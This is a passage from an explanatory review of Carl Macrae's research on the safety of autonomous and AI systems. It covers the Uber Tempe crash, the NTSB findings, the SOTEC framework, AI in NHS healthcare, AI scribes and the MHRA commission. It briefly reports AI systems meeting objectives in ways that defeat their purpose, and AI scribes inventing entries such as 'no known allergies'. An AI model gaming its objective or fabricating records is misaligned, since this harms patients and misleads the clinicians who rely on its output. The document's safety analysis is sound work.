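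Macrae's evidence is weakest for the link between the mileage target and the removal of the second operator, because it consists of two articles by one journalist. Uber instead told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging events easy enough for one person. But it also said that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles, which fits Macrae's account fairly well. Uber later conceded in its safety report that counting miles may create "perverse incentives".

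A second chain concerns braking. In November 2017, according to the press, Uber issued targets that allowed one "bad experience" per ride, and within days it removed the system's ability to brake in an emergency. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that month, so it was protecting the comfort of future customers. The timing suggests a link, but Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced a pause before braking because of false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but it objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften a crash, and with a lack of other defences.

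This also weakens Macrae's idea that a company's values become part of what it builds. He argues that a company that overlooked warnings had built a car that discounted them. He may be right, but engineers at a very careful company would also have had to decide what to do about false alarms.

### Growing no faster than people can learn

Macrae's main theoretical claim is that an organisation should expand its operations only as fast as it can learn from them. He calls it a "learning lag" when cars produce surprises faster than people can examine them. According to the press, near misses at Uber went unreviewed for days, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. An experienced manager followed up these events and warned that the fleet had grown too large for the people who analysed its incidents. A few days before the crash, the manager advised colleagues, "do not drive the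 cars more than is necessary."

The claim, which is the paper's most useful idea, uses airline near-miss analysis to limit growth. It is hard to apply, because Macrae offers no measure of the capacity to learn. An obvious first measure would be the number of serious incidents that nobody has yet reviewed. Developers can also reply that they learn by driving, so driving fewer miles would teach them less. Macrae would presumably answer that Uber was not learning much from the miles it drove and had neglected simulation, which puts nobody at risk.

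Macrae points out that developers of AIS, not just of self-driving cars, often test and improve their systems while the public is already using them or living alongside them. Rules for laboratory experiments may then be too weak, and rules for finished products may not apply at all. Arizona required no application, permit or safety plan from companies that tested self-driving cars with a person on board.

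To learn from such failures, an industry needs what Macrae calls a learning infrastructure, which has seven parts:

- System transparency: people can find out what a system is doing and why, and also what staffing, decisions and commercial pressures surround it.
- Event recording: recorders like those in aircraft capture accidents, routine monitoring picks up small deviations, and staff and the public can report near misses without fear of punishment.
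- Data access: common technical standards and legal protection allow companies to share safety data, which nobody may then use to punish those who supplied it.
- Risk professionals: specialists, trained in psychology and sociology as well as engineering, have the authority to challenge designs and halt operations.
- Systemic investigation: expert investigators, inside companies and across the industry, examine every level of a failure and stay out of questions of blame, as they do in aviation and as HSIB did in healthcare.
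- Safety governance: companies and regulators define the outcomes they want to avoid, and oversee a system from design to everyday use.
- Learning cultures: staff can raise a problem safely, and can act at once if it is urgent.

Nearly all of this is established practice in aviation. Macrae does not say which part to build first, who should pay, or how to make rival companies share data they would prefer to keep private. But a few of the parts were in place for the Tempe investigation. The car had recorded its own data, an independent agency examined them, and US law keeps that agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages. As a result, anybody can follow the crash almost to the tenth of a second. Macrae considered the public record of this accident unique among failures of AIS, so investigators of other failures will usually have less to work with.

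### The safety board's verdict

The NTSB's finding of probable cause is quite different from Macrae's account, which does not rank the causes. The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. Arizona had not overseen the testing sufficiently. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, and tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which Macrae does not mention.

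This is awkward for the essay, which presents these same investigators as the alternative to blaming individuals. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but a reader who sees only its first sentence will conclude that a woman watching television caused the crash. She did fail at her main task, and calling this mere complacency would be too generous. But the NTSB also reported that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made one person's attention its main safeguard.

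The two accounts differ less on remedies. None of the NTSB's six recommendations concerns the operator. In two, the board asks the federal road safety regulator to require and evaluate safety plans from companies that test such cars. In two more, it asks Arizona to demand applications from these companies and have experts review them. In the other two, it asks the association of state vehicle authorities to share the lesson with its members and tells Uber to finish its safety management system. Most of these recommendations fit Macrae's analysis. His paper also covers the commercial pressure, the ignored near misses and the neglect of simulation, which the board explored little or not at all.

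### One accident, and a second use

Much of what Macrae adds comes from the press, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the official record. He repeats a report that a test car was damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash. The NTSB counted only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over about eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. The press figure may include scrapes that happened during manual driving, but Macrae does not discuss the difference between the two counts.

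Macrae calls the framework provisional, an early stage of theorising, because it is based on a single case in a young field, and some of the reporting is contested. He leaves it to later research to show whether the patterns explain failures in healthcare, transport or finance. His other examples include the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms sent American share prices plunging for about 36 minutes, and two Teslas that drove under the sides of lorries in nearly identical accidents three years apart. These examples show that the framework's vocabulary can describe other failures, but Macrae selected them because they fit it.

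A harder test would compare Uber with other companies. Dozens of developers were testing self-driving cars at the time, and some of them surely also had ambitious targets, bored operators and immature software. Researchers need to know how common the 24 patterns were at companies that had no fatal crashes to tell which patterns predict a crash and which are normal in a young industry. The framework also contains no forecast that a later accident could contradict.

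Other researchers have since used SOTEC to anticipate failures. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025), two safety researchers in Australia and Norway interviewed ten experts about AI in aviation and sorted the answers into Macrae's five domains. They found eleven risks, several of them already on the European aviation regulator's list. One of the less familiar risks came from an expert who said that pilots already relied on attractive but uncertified software as their main source of information, against instructions. If so, keeping AI out of safety-critical systems gives less protection than it appears to. Hayes and Skogstad found the framework useful, but its domains are broad enough to hold any answer, so the study could hardly have shown the framework to fail. For instance, they classed regulators' fear that new versions would arrive before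 anyone had assessed the old ones as a structural risk, though it closely resembles Macrae's learning lag, which he counts as epistemic.

They also cite two applications from 2024. Macrae applied the framework to healthcare, and another study applied it to a swarm of robots for a public cloakroom. John Downer, the sociologist who had reviewed *Close Calls*, co-wrote the robot study. Macrae had thanked him for comments on the original SOTEC paper, so neither application came from a complete outsider.

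The most serious difficulty that Hayes and Skogstad report is that investigators may not be able to tell what to fix in a machine-learning system. One of the aviation experts thought it was almost impossible to work back from a bad outcome to what somebody should change in the algorithm or its training. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB could name the rules that failed, such as the one that discarded past positions, and Uber could rewrite them. Macrae's framework would still help investigators examine the staffing, targets and supervision around a machine-learning system, but they might have much less to tell its engineers.

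## Safety of AI in healthcare, 2019 to 2026

Macrae's first article on AI, in April 2019, was a reply to a review by Challen and colleagues of the technical risks of machine learning in medicine. Machine learning software derives its own rules from large sets of examples, so it may make mistakes with patients unlike those in the examples, and often nobody can explain its predictions. Challen and colleagues also worried about clinicians who trust software too much, and about systems that achieve a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Macrae accepted these concerns, but argued that hospitals and regulators also had to govern the organisations that build or use the software.

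### Investigating software that nobody can explain

Challen and colleagues wanted diagnostic software to err on the side of caution. Macrae pointed out that someone first has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. A regulator should find out who decided, on what evidence, and whether the balance suits the hospital that will use the software. A balance that works where radiologists have time to check every flagged scan may not work where they are overwhelmed.

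He treated unexplainable predictions in much the same way. A deep neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a chain of reasons. But when a surgeon makes a mistake, investigators find out what the surgeon knew, how well trained the surgeon was and who was checking the work, without examining the surgeon's brain. Investigators of an AI failure could likewise study the training data, the design decisions and the tests, if the developers had kept records of them.

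This is a good answer to people who think AI failures can't be investigated, but the comparison is imperfect. Investigators can ask a surgeon for an explanation, and they know a good deal about how tired or distracted people behave. With software, they can instead run the same scan through the same version as often as they like. Macrae conceded that some kinds of machine learning might still be too inscrutable for safety-critical work.

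He also questioned the idea that software is safe if it declines to make a prediction when its confidence is low. This is safe only if the clinician who takes over can still do the task. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected in level flight because of uncertain data. The crew had little experience of recovering control by hand at high altitude, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic. Radiologists who have left most chest X-rays to software for years might be in a similar position.

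Macrae proposed that developers publish a safety case before anyone uses an AI system on patients. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the people responsible have controlled the risks, both in the system's design and in the hospital. He also wanted AI systems to have the equivalent of flight recorders, and new rules to let investigators obtain and share the data. The first research he asked for was a map of the risks AI would bring into healthcare, and he began work on one that August.

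### Forty interviews

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024) draws on 40 interviews that Macrae held between August 2019 and August 2021 with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, and he interviewed five of these twice because they were developing new standards at the time. The others were seven people from AI companies, six clinicians, three managers, a human factors specialist and a patient representative. He looked for people with a prominent part in the field and asked them to recommend others. This gave him well-informed interviewees, but it left out ordinary radiologists and nurses who use the software but had no part in introducing it.

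He used template analysis, in which a researcher sorts passages from the transcripts into a prepared list of categories and changes the list when something does not fit. His list was the 24 patterns of risk in the SOTEC framework, which he had built from the Uber crash. The interviews led him to add a 25th, "embedded biases", which hardly arise with a car but matter a great deal in medicine. Hospital records are used both to train the software and to judge it, so software that reproduces unfair treatment may score well.

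He also replaced "existential pressure", which he had found at Uber, with "functionality hype", because nobody he interviewed had described such pressure as a prominent problem. That is weak evidence that the pressure was absent, because the seven company employees had little reason to tell a researcher that their firms were taking risks to survive. In the Uber case, the evidence had come from the chief executive's public remarks.

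In a larger change, Macrae matched every pattern of risk with a source of resilience. The table gives one pair from each of the five domains.

| Domain | Risk | Source of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Disruption amplifier: software labels a scan normal, nobody looks again, and the patient returns six months later | Disruption mitigator: use AI for conditions that doctors have several chances to catch |
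| Organisational | Competency limits: the NHS lacks people who can specify and buy AI | Competency requisites: create roles such as an "AI nurse" to supervise the systems |
| Technological | Hazard masking: software that knows 100 abnormalities finds none of them, and staff take the scan to be normal | Hazard highlighting: make clear what the software cannot detect |
| Epistemic | Competitive secrecy: companies treat their data as commercial property | Cooperative sharing: let approved academics examine the data |
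| Cultural | Functionality hype: suppliers oversell, and users become less careful | Functional prudence: match the claims to what the system can do |

The interviews are most useful for showing how the same software can make care safer or more dangerous. One manager had wanted AI to add a check by looking for errors in scans that radiologists had already read. Hospitals can also use it to take apparently normal X-rays off the radiologist's list, which removes a check because no clinician ever sees them. This saves money, and a developer told Macrae that hospitals might use AI to cut corners and employ fewer people.

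Once a clinic depends on the software, it may be unable to go back to working without it. A clinic that gets results in seconds, while the patient is still in the room, will organise its appointments around that speed. If the supplier then closes, the clinic cannot easily switch to another product, and it may no longer have enough staff to read the scans.

Another developer thought the risks "quite minimal", because nobody would deploy AI without supervision. Other interviewees gave reasons to doubt this. Neural networks can be "highly confident and wrong", so a hospital that sends only the low-confidence cases to a human will miss the worst errors. Radiologists have a system for reporting discrepancies between readings, but many other clinicians do not. For many kinds of care, nobody has measured how often people make mistakes now, so a hospital could not tell whether AI had made care better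 or worse.

Interviewees were also wary of studies that test AI on old data, where, as one clinician said, "it is too easy to fool yourself". They preferred to run new software as a "ghost reader", which analyses current scans without affecting anybody's care. One clinician suggested that hospitals should then keep checking 10% of the images. This would reveal common errors but few rare ones. If software misses a serious finding once in 10,000 scans, a hospital that processes 50,000 scans a year and rechecks a tenth of them will find about one such miss every two years. Hospitals would have to pool their results to learn much faster.

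The regulators worried about how quickly software could be written and changed. Makers of hip implants test a design for a long time before they change it, but one regulator imagined software whose design changed with every patient. The same regulator said a family doctor could write an algorithm at lunchtime and use it that afternoon. Macrae again called this a learning lag, and again offered no measure of the capacity to learn.

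Several of the sources of resilience are little more than the risks restated as their opposites. For example, the remedy for "governance gaps" is "governance systems", which does not help a hospital much. Macrae did not report how many people raised each concern, or test whether hospitals with these strengths had fewer accidents. He called the result an initial map, which is fair. It covers the period before ChatGPT, when most of the discussion was about software that reads medical images.

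### Rehearsing an accident

Macrae's next project dealt with what should happen after a failure. According to Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents*, the project ran from 2023 to 2024, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation and a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems funded it. The CQC was the partner. According to TEQSA, Macrae has also been the CQC's national professional adviser for patient safety, so he had inside knowledge of the regulator by 2026, when he opposed its merger with HSSIB.

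The plan was to invent a serious accident and rehearse the response. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* gives the example of image-screening software that misses a diagnosis in many patients. Participants would first work out what could cause this and what should prevent it. They would then identify the smaller incidents likely to come before it, and the data that developers, hospitals, regulators and investigators would each need. Next they would simulate the whole investigation, at every level of the health service, and use the experience to decide what professional roles, policies and rules the NHS needed.

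Rehearsing accidents is a sensible way to prepare for them while they are still rare. A rehearsal could show, for instance, that a hospital has no record of which software version it was running on a given day. But a rehearsal cannot show how likely the accident is, and it will not uncover a kind of failure that none of the participants can imagine.

The University of York has reported only preliminary results. The participants explored possible incidents and their precursors in several kinds of care, then concentrated on medical imaging, where regulators and clinicians began to build the detailed scenario. The simulated investigation had not yet taken place.

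### When an AI scribe makes something up

By 2026 a different kind of AI was spreading through the NHS. AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, draft a record of the conversation between clinician and patient. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that this allows the clinician to look at the patient instead of a screen and review the draft afterwards. NHS England's July 2026 letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, also cited productivity and a lighter administrative burden.

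HSSIB announced an investigation of scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone is coming to understand the risks, and that national work on scribes has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

AI scribes sometimes write down things that nobody said. Suppose a doctor forgets to ask about allergies, and the scribe adds "no known allergies" to the note. The doctor signs it, and a month later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin to the patient, who is allergic to it.

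The doctor could have caught the error, but it would have been easy to miss because it is what doctors usually write. In Macrae's terms, relying on the doctor to catch it is a vigilance dependency, like the Uber car's reliance on its operator. After the harm, an investigator would need the recording, the scribe's draft, the signed note and the software version. Macrae's proposal for flight recorders would mean keeping all of these, including recordings of private consultations, which many patients may dislike.

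The hospital would know of one strange note, while the supplier might have seen the same fault in twenty hospitals, and they might not tell each other. A regulator told Macrae that some companies believed they could not use patient data to look for problems and improve their algorithms. HSSIB also found signs that AI incident reporting is too immature for anyone to be confident that new risks are being identified.

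In an investigation of the kind Macrae recommends, investigators would look beyond the sentence about allergies and ask whether the note had an allergy field that the software had to fill, how many minutes the doctor had to check the note, and whether the hospital had tested the scribe in its own clinics. HSSIB intends to use an analysis framework designed for AI systems in general, but does not name it.

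Macrae keeps such investigations separate from blame, so somebody else has to decide who is responsible. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports in *AI in healthcare* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the scribe cannot be responsible. The doctor who signed the note is the obvious candidate. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that relying on clinicians to check AI shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot depend on these checks. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, similarly warns about people who are nominally responsible for decisions that a system has in practice already made.

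Nobody knows how often AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) concludes that the evidence shows hazards at many points, from the design of a system to the way staff act on its output, but is not good enough to estimate the rate or severity of harm. This uncertainty supports Macrae's call for continuous monitoring, though it does not show that AI scribes are dangerous. Delaying their introduction also leaves clinicians typing notes, with less time for patients. One of Macrae's interviewees complained that full governance of every system on trial would leave it "bunged up in committees for months". Hospitals could reasonably introduce scribes quickly if they compared a sample of notes with the recordings and slowed down if they found serious errors.

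### The National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI. The government wants the NHS to lead the world's health services in using AI, and helping it do so was part of the commission's mission, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission reported on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

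Its main recommendations, summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), are close to what Macrae had been asking for:

- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages. Like a learner driver, a model would first work under close supervision. One of Macrae's interviewees had compared the caution needed to the man who walked in front of early motor cars with a red flag.
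- Monitoring should continue for as long as a device is in use. HTN, a health technology news site, adds that manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance.
- The public should be able to look up the safety of a particular device, including any adverse incidents. Macrae had wanted more than this in 2019, since a published safety case would also explain how the developer and the hospital had controlled the risks.
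- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement, which according to HTN include financial penalties.

The penalties fit least well with Macrae's warnings about fear of punishment. Fining a company for concealing a fault differs from punishing a nurse for admitting a mistake, and a company may need the threat of a fine. But manufacturers would report problems to the same body that could fine them, which is a good reason to have a separate investigator such as HSSIB.

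In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, particularly welcomed the emphasis on shared responsibility. She also supported a recommendation that the MHRA should advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device. Jennifer Dixon, a commissioner and chief executive of the Health Foundation, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. A regulator had told Macrae nearly the same thing years earlier, that hospitals needed to be as rigorous in deploying a product as its makers were in developing it. The government has promised to respond but gave no date when the report came out.

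Macrae is not one of the twelve commissioners the MHRA named. Working groups also advised the commissioners, but the MHRA listed only their members' organisations, so it is unclear whether he took part. In his interview study, Macrae cited a 2022 paper on auditing medical algorithms co-written by Alastair Denniston, the commission's chair. By 2026 many people in the field wanted continuous monitoring, so the similarity between Macrae's proposals and the commission's is not evidence that the commission got them from him.

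### Cambridge and honours

Macrae was a research professor at THIS Institute in Cambridge by 20 May 2026, when he gave evidence to MPs about HSSIB. He leads its research on how healthcare organisations manage and integrate AI, with an emphasis on safety and reliability, and a broader programme on quality and safety across the health system. Clark, in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*, reports his view that using AI safely will require the bodies that regulate professionals, providers and products to work much more closely with each other and with those that represent patients. The invented allergy note would concern all of them, since a doctor signed it, a company made the software, a hospital bought it and a patient was injured.

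He also told Clark that healthcare struggles with basics that other industries take for granted, such as giving the number keys on every device the same layout.

The British Psychological Society's Division of Occupational Psychology gave Macrae its 2024 award for outstanding contribution to the field. TEQSA also lists him as a fellow of the society and of the Academy of Social Sciences, and as an honorary professor at the University of Stavanger's centre for resilience in healthcare in Norway. He has been an academic visitor at Stanford, the University of California San Francisco, the Australian National University and Cranfield.
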